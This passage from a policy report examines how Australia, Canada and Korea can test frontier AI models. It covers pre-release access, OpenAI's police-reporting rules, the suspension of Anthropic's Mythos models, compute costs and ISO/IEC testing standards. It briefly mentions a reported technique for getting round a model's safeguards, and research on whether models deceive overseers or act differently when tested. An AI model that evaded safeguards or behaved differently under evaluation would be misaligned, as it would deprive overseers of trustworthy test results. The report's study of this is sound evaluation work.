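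The American arrangements were still changing that summer. On 4 August, White House officials and company executives discussed giving government testers up to 30 days to examine how well closed models that pose significant national security risks can carry out cyberattacks. A month is long enough only for an agency that has its tests ready. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours for a successful run on the Zero Energy network, so 12 consecutive runs would take about three weeks. An agency that had already built 12 copies of the network could finish them in about two days.

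The participants also discussed leaving out open-weight models. That would make the scheme easier to run, but it would exclude the models for which testing before release matters most. A company can withdraw a closed model when somebody finds a serious fault, as Anthropic showed in June, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Pre-release testing doesn't rule out surprises either. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, its own teams, the US government, the British institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Three days after launch, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round them. Anthropic maintains that the technique was minor and that weaker models could do the same things. If so, the testers hadn't missed much. Still, an agency that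 approves a model before launch will need a way to revise its opinion afterwards.

### OpenAI's protocols after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violence. The company's software had flagged the account, and a human reviewer then decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police. The shooter later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

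Canadian ministers wanted to know how that threshold worked. It governs what the company's staff do after a conversation, so the ministers could not have learned this by testing ChatGPT. They needed the company's internal rules, and probably its records as well. An outsider can learn little from a written rule such as "report credible and imminent threats" without seeing which cases the reviewers reported and which they did not.

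O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She committed the company to strengthening its criteria for reporting users to the police, setting up a direct contact with Canadian police forces, referring people in distress to local help, and getting better at catching banned users who return. She wrote that, under its newer criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in 2025. She also offered to work with the Canadian government on the criteria and to be transparent about reporting to the police. She didn't mention the Canadian institute in the letter or offer it any documents.

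In April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, a claim CTV News put in its headline, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. But on 30 April he told reporters that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms, according to *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, a Canadian Press report carried by Narcity. Asked how far the talks had got, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

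Eleven weeks after the shooting, the institute was still working out what it would receive and had no findings to report. Solomon may have spoken too soon in April, or he may have mistaken an offer of access for access itself. The public could not tell from his first statement whether anyone had read anything. A minister who announces access should say which documents the agency holds and when it will report on them.

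Solomon also insisted that the government had to see what was in the material before it could regulate. That is sensible, because a rule written without knowledge of how companies review accounts might lead them to send the police many false alarms. But OpenAI had no legal duty to hurry, so waiting for its documents gave the company some influence over when it would be regulated.

Even with the full protocols, the institute could not have judged O'Leary's claim about the newer criteria. It would also need a sample of old cases with the personal details removed, including some that reviewers had closed without telling anyone, and people who could apply the new criteria to them. This work is closer to an audit than an AI evaluation, so the institute would have to borrow specialists in policing and mental health.

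### How the Mythos models reached other countries

The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a middle power can get access to a restricted model, and how quickly it can lose it. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release, and in April 2026 gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Britain got access through its AI institute, while Korea had none at first. Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"* quotes a Korean lawmaker, Lee Hae-min, complaining about this contrast.

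The Korean government then lobbied for admission. On 11 May, the science ministry brought the foreign ministry, the intelligence service, financial regulators, the Korean institute and KISA together to meet Anthropic's head of global policy. Digital Today named White House opposition to expanding the project and Korea's lack of a memorandum with the company as obstacles. On 2 June, Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Reuters reported the next day that KISA had secured access, alongside large Korean companies. Korea did not sign a memorandum with Anthropic until two weeks later.

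The conditions of entry favoured some countries over others. Applicants had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Australia and Canada together have about 70 million. An attack on a hospital network or power company that serves one middle power would therefore affect far fewer people than an attack on a typical partner, however badly the country needed that service. Samsung's products are used all over the world, which gives Korea an advantage that Australia mostly lacks.

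KISA joined to look for weaknesses in software. The first European Union body to get access to the model was also a cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Such agencies want to know what the model can find in a bank's code. A safety institute would also want to know whether the model deceives its users or behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. KISA could work with the Korean institute on those questions if Anthropic's conditions allow it.

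On 12 June, nine days after KISA's access became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everybody. Hong (2026) reported in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* that the order had in effect blocked the Korean agencies and companies that had just joined Glasswing.

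The reasons for the order were unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no details and that the company believed it stemmed from the technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Post instead linked it to a Korean telecom operator's alleged ties to China, according to Nam's *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (2026). Both may have played a part. Anthropic's officials refused to discuss the matter at the opening of their Seoul office on 17 June, and the next day Korea's science ministry announced its memorandum with the company.

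It is also unclear exactly what access the Koreans lost. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, and Glasswing's members had received the older Mythos Preview on 2 June. By that account, KISA could have kept using Mythos Preview, but the Korean reports treat "Mythos" as a single model and say access to it was cut off.

American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that a letter from the US Commerce Department on 26 June let Anthropic supply the model to some "trusted partners". The government lifted its controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating with it that day over Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced the same day that access to both models was back, but did not name the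 countries or organisations that had regained Mythos 5.

### Whether early access requires a frontier lab at home

A pessimist could argue from these cases that Australia, Canada and Korea cannot get early access to models. On this view, companies share unreleased models only with governments that can compel them or give them something useful in return. A government can compel only the companies on its own territory, and a country without a frontier lab has nothing to offer that American and British testers don't already supply. In any case, the US government can block foreign access.

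An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and each additional tester adds another way it could leak. But companies also benefit from outside testers, who find faults that are cheaper to fix before launch.

The premise about territory is weaker than it looks. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but that gives it no hold over OpenAI or Anthropic, and both have let the British institute test models before launch. Its skill seems a likelier explanation. (A government can also make testing a legal condition of selling in its market, which reaches foreign companies.)

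The claim that other countries have nothing to offer is the easiest to challenge. In the Network's language tests, some attacks worked in Korean but failed in English, and a company would surely rather learn of such a weakness before launch than after. The testing could fit into a short window, since one Korean speaker could grade a full set of answers in less than two working weeks. Japan is a more direct counterexample. It has no frontier lab, yet Anthropic names Japan's institute alongside the American and British ones when describing arrangements that involve early access. Anthropic gives no details, and Japan's institute may have received far less than Britain's, but the arrangement still shows that a country without a frontier lab can get some early access.

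Washington can block access, and the June order was not the only time it used its influence. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). But countries with a frontier lab are exposed to this power as well as countries without one. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, yet the June order covered British citizens as much as Koreans, and the British institute lost its early access for 17 days that autumn.

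The argument supports the weaker conclusion that a middle power can win early access but cannot rely on keeping it. An agency that builds its whole programme around unreleased American models could be idle for weeks. Agencies should therefore have other work ready, such as tests of released and open-weight models.

Australia also has an indirect route through its agreement with Britain, which aims at sharing information on new capabilities and risks (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The Australian institute might learn what British testers found in an unreleased model without using the model itself, if the company's terms with Britain permit that. The government's review of the Medicare breach recommended that Australia explore secondments and technical placements with frontier labs. An Australian engineer inside a lab would see a great deal, but would presumably have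 to keep most of it confidential.

### Deep access and what the public can check

Even an agency with all the access it wants may be unable to prove its findings to others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original safeguards on Fable 5 and the improved set that Anthropic built after the June order. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Its announcement gives no numbers or methods from those tests, so readers can't tell how many attacks the researchers tried or how many succeeded. Anthropic also reports that the new safeguards block the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't describe the test behind that figure.

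Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details of which attacks came closest to working would help attackers. But here the company whose product was tested reported the testers' verdict, at a time when it wanted to reassure its customers.

If an Australian or Korean agency gave the public a verdict of this kind, ministers and journalists would soon ask to see the proof. The agency could prepare by agreeing with the company on what it may publish before it examines any material. The company might, for instance, agree that the agency can always publish its overall conclusion, its level of confidence and a description of what the company made it leave out. A second agency could then examine the same material under the same terms and say whether it agreed.

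## Computing power for evaluation and safety research

An agency that has a model's weights can examine the model without the developer's help if it has computers large enough to run it. Most of the computing power for this comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI. Asking a model test questions takes far less computing power than retraining it to see whether its safeguards can be removed, and that retraining takes far less than building a frontier model.

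An agency can buy its own chips, rent time on a cloud company's chips, or borrow computing power from a frontier lab. If it buys, it decides who uses the machines and can keep test questions secret, but it pays for the chips even when they are idle. If it rents, it pays by the hour and can switch to newer chips, so long as the cloud company has any to spare. Borrowing is the cheapest option, and Anthropic has promised to lend computing power to the US government's testers. But the lab can end the loan, and it may be able to see how the agency tests the lab's products.

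### What fits on one server

An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the model fits on one server with 128 gigabytes to spare.

The model needs the spare memory to store intermediate results for every token it has read or written. If each token takes up 100 kilobytes (an assumed figure that varies a lot between models), 128 gigabytes will hold about 1.3 million tokens. That is plenty for short questions, but an AI agent on a long task may accumulate 100,000 tokens, and the server could run only about a dozen such agents at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need 15 chips, which would require a second server.

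For many tests, one server is enough. In the Network's second joint exercise, the institutes gave each model up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. If answers average 500 tokens and the server produces 1,000 tokens a second across many conversations, it would generate one model's answers in all ten languages in about an hour. Grading the answers in just one language took far longer, so an institute short of money should hire people to grade answers in languages such as Farsi before it buys a second server.

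Some research on a model's internal workings can also be done on one server. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers look in these numbers for signs that, for example, the model recognises a test. With 60 layers, 8,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, the model produces about one megabyte per token. A thousand transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would fill nearly ten terabytes, an amount of storage a university department can easily afford.

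Retraining the whole model takes much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter, because the computer has to store a more precise copy of the parameter and a running record of how to adjust it. The total is 16,000 gigabytes, which would take 114 chips before any working memory, so a team needs at least 15 servers with 120 chips in total. Comparing three versions of the model at once, each retrained on different data, takes several hundred chips. A team can use fewer chips to test whether someone could remove the safeguards if it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. That may fit on a single server with larger chips.

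Researchers need a lab's own cluster to answer other questions. To find out when a frontier model begins to deceive its overseers, for example, they would have to examine it repeatedly during training. Labs rarely publish how much computation a training run takes, so the table assumes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, chips working at 40% of their rated speed, and a rental price of US$4 per chip per hour.

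| Work | Chips | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 699 prompts in ten languages, one model | 8 | 1 hour | US$32 |
| Retraining every parameter of the trillion-parameter model | 120 | Two weeks (assumed) | About US$160,000 |
| Training a frontier model | 100,000 | Nearly ten months | About US$2.8 billion |

The prices are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the second row and the third. Power capacity shows a similar gap. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so Colossus 2 has enough power for nearly 95,000 such servers.

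### What Canada offers its researchers

In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$2 billion over five years for AI compute. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides this into up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing and up to C$300 million to help companies pay for compute.

The biggest public project is a new AI supercomputer. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* offers about C$890 million over seven years to build and run it, an average of C$127 million a year, which is nearly 13 times the annual budget of the Canadian institute. A university or non-profit body must lead the project, and academic researchers and companies doing research will share the machine. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, expects to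 announce the winner early in 2027. ISED's *Program guide* sets a target of significant service 18 months after the contract is signed, so researchers will probably not be able to use the machine until the second half of 2028.

The programme's five priorities are capacity, speed, room to grow, Canadian control and economic benefit. Safety is not among them, although the programme can fund work on the "safe, ethical, and responsible use of AI" as one of many eligible activities. A safety team will therefore have to compete for computing time with people designing drugs and training commercial models.

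A smaller part of the strategy may be more useful to the Canadian institute. The National Research Council and Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, are to set up a secure computing facility for government and industry research, including national security research. The council already runs the institute's government-directed projects, and an agency that tests AI models' hacking skills needs a secure place to do so.

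In the meantime, the strategy provides up to C$200 million to expand existing public systems. One candidate for this money is the national AI computing service that the Digital Research Alliance of Canada set up in 2023 with partners including Mila and the Vector Institute, both of which do safety research. The Logic reported that in 2022 the alliance received applications for almost five times as much time on its AI chips as it could provide.

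Canadian researchers can also use computing power abroad. On 30 October 2026 Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, whose network includes 14 supercomputers. Canadians can now apply to use one of them, JUPITER in Germany. The British-led Alignment Project, to which the Canadian institute contributes, also offers its researchers access to computing power, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

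The AI Compute Access Fund has grown fastest, but AI safety researchers at public institutions such as universities can't use it. The government added C$700 million in 2026, which brought the fund to C$1 billion. It is open only to Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees that have revenue or substantial investment and a plan to sell an AI product. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reports that the fund had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies by late November. The latest call for proposals was for health and life sciences, but a start-up that sells safety testing might qualify under a future call.

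The fund's changing rules show how hard it is to decide whose compute counts as national. Under ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), a multinational cloud company counted as domestic if it had a Canadian registered entity and kept the equipment and data in Canada. The fund paid two thirds of such a company's bill. It now pays up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% otherwise. Ownership also matters for a safety agency because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities with a warrant demand data that American companies store abroad, which could include the agency's secret test questions.

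### What Korea and Australia offer

Korea has bought chips on a larger scale. The government used a 2025 supplementary budget to secure 10,104 of them (2,256 H200s and 7,848 newer B200s) and allocated them to 215 projects in industry, universities, research institutes and national AI programmes. In June 2026 it committed about 2 trillion won to roughly 10,000 more. Choi Ho reports in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (2026) that Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group will take part in the programme. All three are Korean, although the government had opened this round to foreign companies for the first time (Choi Ho, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지*, 2026).

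Only 51.8% of the first 10,104 chips were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites the Korean news agency Newsis. The roughly 4,870 idle chips could run about 600 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Some may be idle because projects started late, but it is hard to argue that Korea lacks chips for its safety researchers.

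Public researchers can get time on some of the state-funded machines. Since 20 July, Samsung SDS has run a service for universities and government research institutes that can't easily obtain large computers of their own, according to Choi Ho's *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구용 GPU 컴퓨팅 서비스 개시* (2026). Lee Jae-sung's *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구 지원 서비스 개시* (2026) reports that the service offers clusters of H100 and B300 chips until March 2027. The Korean institute is part of ETRI, so it appears to be among the intended users.

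In a second offer, in October, the government lent out 480 of the new B300 chips free for 43 days. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*, reports that start-ups, smaller firms, universities and research institutes could apply for one to four servers each. The offer was a trial of a service that the government plans to run in full in 2027. One server was enough to test a large open-weight model, and four might have retrained a medium-sized one. But 43 days is short for a research project. The government also chose applicants by type of organisation and reserved none of the chips for safety work.

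Korea also plans a national AI computing centre. In October 2025 a group led by Samsung SDS applied to build it in Haenam, with about 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. Companies will own part of the centre and expect a return, so its ordinary prices may be too high for a public agency.

Australia has two main public supercomputing centres. The National Computational Infrastructure in Canberra runs Gadi, and the Pawsey centre in Perth runs Setonix. Researchers apply each year for time on these machines through a national scheme based on scientific merit, so AI safety projects have to compete with projects in climate modelling and astronomy.

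Both machines were designed mainly for scientific simulation, which makes them awkward for this work. Gadi entered service with 640 Nvidia V100 chips of 32 gigabytes each, and the weights of the trillion-parameter model would fill 32 of them. The chips in Setonix have 128 gigabytes each, so eight can hold the weights but leave almost no memory for processing a conversation. CSIRO is a partner in both centres and has its own cluster of newer chips. The Australian institute could probably use these through CSIRO, or it could rent chips. At US$4 per chip per hour, a rented eight-chip server costs about US$280,000 a year, roughly as much as two of the specialists the institute wants to hire.

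### Whether national compute buys influence over safety

Supporters of national compute could argue that it gives a country a say in AI safety. A government with enough chips can study models independently, keep its best researchers at home, and perhaps offer capacity to a frontier lab in return for access.

The biggest difficulty is that closed models run only on computers chosen by their makers. An agency that tests GPT-6.2 Astra sends its questions to OpenAI's service, and the price of each run covers the chips. If OpenAI refuses access, even 10,000 chips in Korea would not let an agency test the model. The agency will still want some computers of its own for simulated networks and records, but these needs are modest.

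Chips are also a weak offer to a frontier lab. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) reports an estimate that the whole of Canada has 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, less than a third of the power of Colossus 2. In November the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to another 500 megawatts, using guarantees that would make private data centres easier to finance. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, called that "quite a lot right now" but thought it might be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. In any case the government has promised this capacity to companies, and it can't also trade it for access to models. (A country's approval of new data centres, or its memory chip industry, may give it more to bargain with.)

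Another objection to buying chips is that they age quickly. Nvidia lists the B300 as having 1.5 times the memory of the B200 and, for some kinds of work, 1.5 times the speed. Suppose an eight-chip server costs US$400,000 to buy. Compared with renting at US$280,000 a year, and ignoring electricity and staff, buying pays for itself in about 17 months if the server is always busy. At the 51.8% use recorded in Korea, it would take about 33 months, and by then the agency may want a newer server. A small institute that tests in occasional bursts should therefore rent, unless it needs its own machines for secrecy.

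Renting is also risky because providers serve small customers last when compute is scarce. BetaKit reports that data centre developers would rather sell to an established foreign firm with good credit than to a Canadian start-up, and quotes Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab: "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price." A public agency is a more reliable payer than a start-up, but it wants only a few servers for a few weeks, which does little to help a developer finance a building.

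Owners depend on foreign companies too. Korea expects up to 260,000 chips from Nvidia for its companies and its government. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, the science minister reported that the company still intended to supply them, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). Korea's programme is not fully under national control if the departure of a foreign chief executive can raise doubts about its supply. In Canada, ISED requires safeguards to limit when a foreign party could restrict the use of the new supercomputer, but it accepts that some components will be foreign-made. It also warns applicants that the price of advanced chips has risen sharply.

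The US government can also control exports of these chips, a power it has used mainly against China. A January 2025 rule would have capped sales to most countries but exempted Australia, Canada, Korea, Japan and Britain. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The United States has so far treated its middle-power allies well, but the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's newest models made no exception for allies.

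That order is also the best answer to these objections. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours, but a new export ban would not stop a server already running in Daejeon or Montreal. An agency with such a server and a downloaded open-weight model can continue its research without anyone's permission, and another country's institute can check the result.

Safety research on open-weight models matters in its own right because nobody can recall these models, but its findings may not apply to closed ones. A method that detects deception in an open-weight model may fail on a stronger closed model that was trained differently, and outsiders can't test this unless the developer gives them access. If the method looks promising, the developer has a good reason to try it. Research can influence developers in this way, but slowly, and the influence depends on the quality of the research.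 Owning more chips helps only if safety researchers get to use them.

Governments could arrange that by reserving a small share of their computing power. Two per cent of Korea's first 10,104 chips is about 200, enough to retrain the trillion-parameter model on 120 of them and run tests on ten more servers at the same time. Canada could reserve a similar share of its supercomputer when it signs the contract in 2027, before other users come to depend on the whole machine.

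## Technical standards for testing AI

Helping to write a technical standard takes patience and skilled people but almost no computing power, so a country can do it without a frontier lab or a large data centre. Korea has gone furthest. ETRI, the laboratory that houses the Korean institute, led the writing of an international document on testing AI systems, published in November 2025, and is now editing another on red teaming.

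A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement that a standards body issues. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract adopts it. For example, a hospital's purchase contract might require the supplier to test its software according to a named standard. The supplier would then have to run those tests even if no law required them.

Several other kinds of document look similar. The Canadian team's way of comparing answers in Farsi and English is a research method, which another team can change whenever it likes. A guideline is advice from a single organisation or government. Korea's science ministry and its internet security agency, KISA, published one on red teaming for AI security on 7 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026), and they can revise it without consulting another country.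 A company's safety policy, such as OpenAI's criteria for reporting users to the police, binds only the company, which can rewrite it. A law applies to people who never agreed to it. (Australia's planned AI Standards are legal duties, despite their name.)

### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country.

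*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure for proposing a new document. A national body can propose one, as can a few others, including the committee's secretariat and some outside organisations formally linked to the committee. A safety institute has to persuade its national body to make the proposal. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's participating members, the countries active in its work, then vote on whether to start the project.

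Starting a project requires a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote. In a committee of this size, at least five of the members voting yes must also promise experts to do the work. One country therefore can't start a project alone, but Korea, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Britain could together supply the experts. If only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, the committee can ask for permission to proceed with fewer than five. That exception might suit tests for the most dangerous AI abilities, which few countries know how to run.

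| Stage | What happens | Time in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
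| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

At their usual lengths, the votes and one round of comments take 38 weeks. Most of the remaining time goes on drafting, meetings and replies, since the committee has to answer every comment. A project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

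A committee can shorten the process by skipping the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. It can also publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document that doesn't go through the enquiry stage, while still working towards a full International Standard. The AI testing documents discussed below are all Technical Specifications, though press releases usually call them standards.

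### Equal votes and unequal staff

Korea's vote counts as much as that of the United States. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper. A draft passes the later votes if two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If exactly those 39 members voted and none abstained, ten could block a draft, so Australia, Canada, Korea, Japan, Singapore and Britain would need four allies to do so.

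Much of the influence comes earlier, when experts in a working group decide what goes into the draft. They decide by consensus, which the rules define as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The group's leaders judge whether an objection meets that test, and even a sustained objection does not automatically block the draft. A rich company can afford to send people to every meeting, and a multinational may have employees in several countries' delegations. The policy paper warns that industry could capture the process, because the national bodies are general standards organisations and mostly lack deep expertise in AI.

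A safety institute could correct some of that imbalance fairly cheaply. Assuming a specialist costs A$200,000 a year, a quarter of their time on a project for three years would cost A$150,000. Building a cyber range like Zero Energy might cost nearly three times as much in staff time alone. But the specialist would have to keep attending, and a small institute might struggle to spare the same person for three years.

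### What ETRI has written

ETRI's main achievement is part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, a 34-page overview published on 3 November 2025. A joint working group of the AI and software engineering committees developed it. Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher at ETRI, first proposed the document and edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting, a company that grew out of ETRI. Korea therefore had a strong influence on the drafting, although the rules require editors to set aside their national position and follow the group's instructions. Testing companies such as STA also stand to benefit from standards that call for more tests.

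Part 2 adapts existing methods of software testing to AI. Testers first work out which failures would matter most and concentrate on those. They then check both the training data and the model. In bias testing, they look for unfair results for particular groups. In adversarial testing, they alter an input to provoke a mistake, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign to see whether a car's software misreads it. In drift testing, they check whether performance declines in use, as it might when a hospital replaces the scanner whose images a model was trained to read.

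The work grew out of two Korean projects on testing AI in medical devices. A model that reads scans has a defined job, and doctors can usually establish the right answer. Breaking into a company's computer network is not part of a frontier model's intended job, so testing only how well it does that job won't show whether it can break in. Part 2 is mainly about product quality. It could help an agency organise a test for a dangerous ability, but the agency would have to devise the test itself.

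Part 7, on red teaming, is more relevant to the risks that worry governments. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI proposed it and that Jeon is the editor. Its official scope covers guidance on terms, risks, ways of attacking a system, and how to plan exercises and report findings. It applies to every type of AI system, so a team could use it when testing an agent's hacking skills. But the scope doesn't name any dangerous ability that testers must look for, and because the document only gives guidance, a company can hardly be said to pass or fail it.

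The committee registered part 7 as a project on 15 April 2025, and ETRI aims to finish it in December 2027, about four months before the 36-month limit. DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as an approved work item, which means the committee has accepted the project but has not yet issued a committee draft for comment.

Singapore proposed part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, which covers AI systems that take a written prompt and produce text. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, says that quality "encompasses safety". It names risks such as false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Red teams would attack the system only through prompts, so the document would not cover attacks such as planting harmful examples in the training data.

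Part 8 might therefore include a test of whether a chatbot explains how to make a poison. It would be much less useful for testing an AI agent with passwords and internet access. The Medicare breach and the attacks during the British institute's tests in July 2026 involved agents that acted on other people's systems. A test limited to text input and output would miss most of that behaviour.

The proposal also leaves out figures such as a minimum number of prompts. One tester could follow the document using ten prompts and another using a thousand. If neither saw a harmful answer, the 95% interval for the true rate of harmful answers would run up to 28% for the first and only 0.4% for the second. A fixed minimum might soon be unsuitable for a new kind of model, but the document could at least require testers to publish the number of prompts and the interval.

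Part 8 was still a draft in April 2026, when news reports described it as a new standard that Singapore had introduced. The committee took it on in September 2025, and ISO records that a working group has prepared a text.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | What it asks of a tester | Stage | Dangerous capabilities or product quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: overview | Choose tests by risk; check data, model and performance in use | Published November 2025 | Mainly product quality |
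| 7: red teaming | Follow guidance on planning, attacking and reporting | In preparation; target December 2027 | Either; the scope names no dangerous capability |
| 8: text generators | Combine benchmarks with attacks through prompts, and document the results | In preparation; working group has a draft | Product quality and some misuse, but hardly any action by agents |
| 10 and 11: ontology and benchmarks | Not yet settled | Planned by ETRI | Too early to tell |

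### Canada's smaller part

Canada has funded work on AI standards since 2021 through the Standards Council of Canada, a government-owned corporation. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) puts this funding at C$8.6 million over five years, about 2% of the C$443.8 million in the second phase of the national AI strategy. The money supported one programme that brings people together to work on AI standards and another on conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

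ISED's evaluation excluded this part of the strategy because the council is a Crown corporation, so it doesn't show whether the C$8.6 million changed any standard or helped any company prove that its product was safe. Conformity assessment could still be valuable, because a good standard is of little use to a Canadian hospital if nobody in the country is qualified to check a supplier's claim to have met it.

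Canada and Britain put standards first among their priorities when they renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the two governments will work on interoperable standards and later identify priority areas for common international ones. Interoperable standards can differ in detail, as long as evidence gathered under one is useful under the other. A company might then give Canadian buyers the records of a British security check instead of paying for a second one.

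The plan doesn't name a document, a deadline or a committee. It also concerns AI security, which may mean protecting models from theft and tampering more than testing what they can do. A common format for reporting evaluations would probably be the most useful early choice, because the Canadian institute has already written detailed guidance on what such a report should contain.

### How safety institutes could take part

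The 2024 policy paper argued that safety institutes were well placed to help with standards because they combine technical skill with the standing of a public body. It compared three arrangements and rated each for speed of response, legitimacy and expertise.

Under the first arrangement, the institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, would write standards for themselves. According to the paper, this group would probably be quick and expert, and could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models. But other countries might reject standards written by a group of mostly rich American allies. The second arrangement would add China, or consist of the United States and China alone, and would suit subjects such as how to respond to incidents. The third would use the existing international committee, with the institutes advising their national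 bodies and nominating experts. The paper rated this option high for legitimacy but low for speed and expertise.

The third arrangement has made the most visible progress. Singapore's proposal for part 8 cites the Network's first two joint tests, the Japanese institute's red-teaming guide, and two free testing tools, Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The institutes' practical work has therefore reached the committee, at least as a model for what a standard might contain. Through the committee, it can also reach countries outside the Network. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts were due at the committee's meeting in Singapore in April 2026, with participants from China and the United States.

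The first arrangement has produced less than the paper proposed. The Network has agreed on shared methods, but only as guidance, and it has not set a common threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. It is much easier to agree on how to keep logs than on how much help with a weapon is too much, and several members have no power to enforce a threshold.

The Network could also seek a formal link with the committee. An outside organisation with the highest grade of link can propose new documents and have its experts lead projects, but it can't vote. ISO/IEC require it to be a legal entity. That would probably rule out the Network, which is an arrangement among governments and has no secretariat. A lower grade doesn't have this requirement and would let the Network's representatives join a working group, but not lead it. For now, going through national bodies looks simpler.

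### Does writing the test shape the rule?

The argument for assigning scarce staff to standards is that people who write testing standards can influence the law without being legislators. If a law says that a powerful model must be "adequately tested", for example, a court or regulator has to decide what that means, and can use the definition in a published standard. A middle power would need unusually few resources to gain influence this way. But it depends on AI companies adopting the standard, on the method staying valid as models improve, and on laws referring to it.

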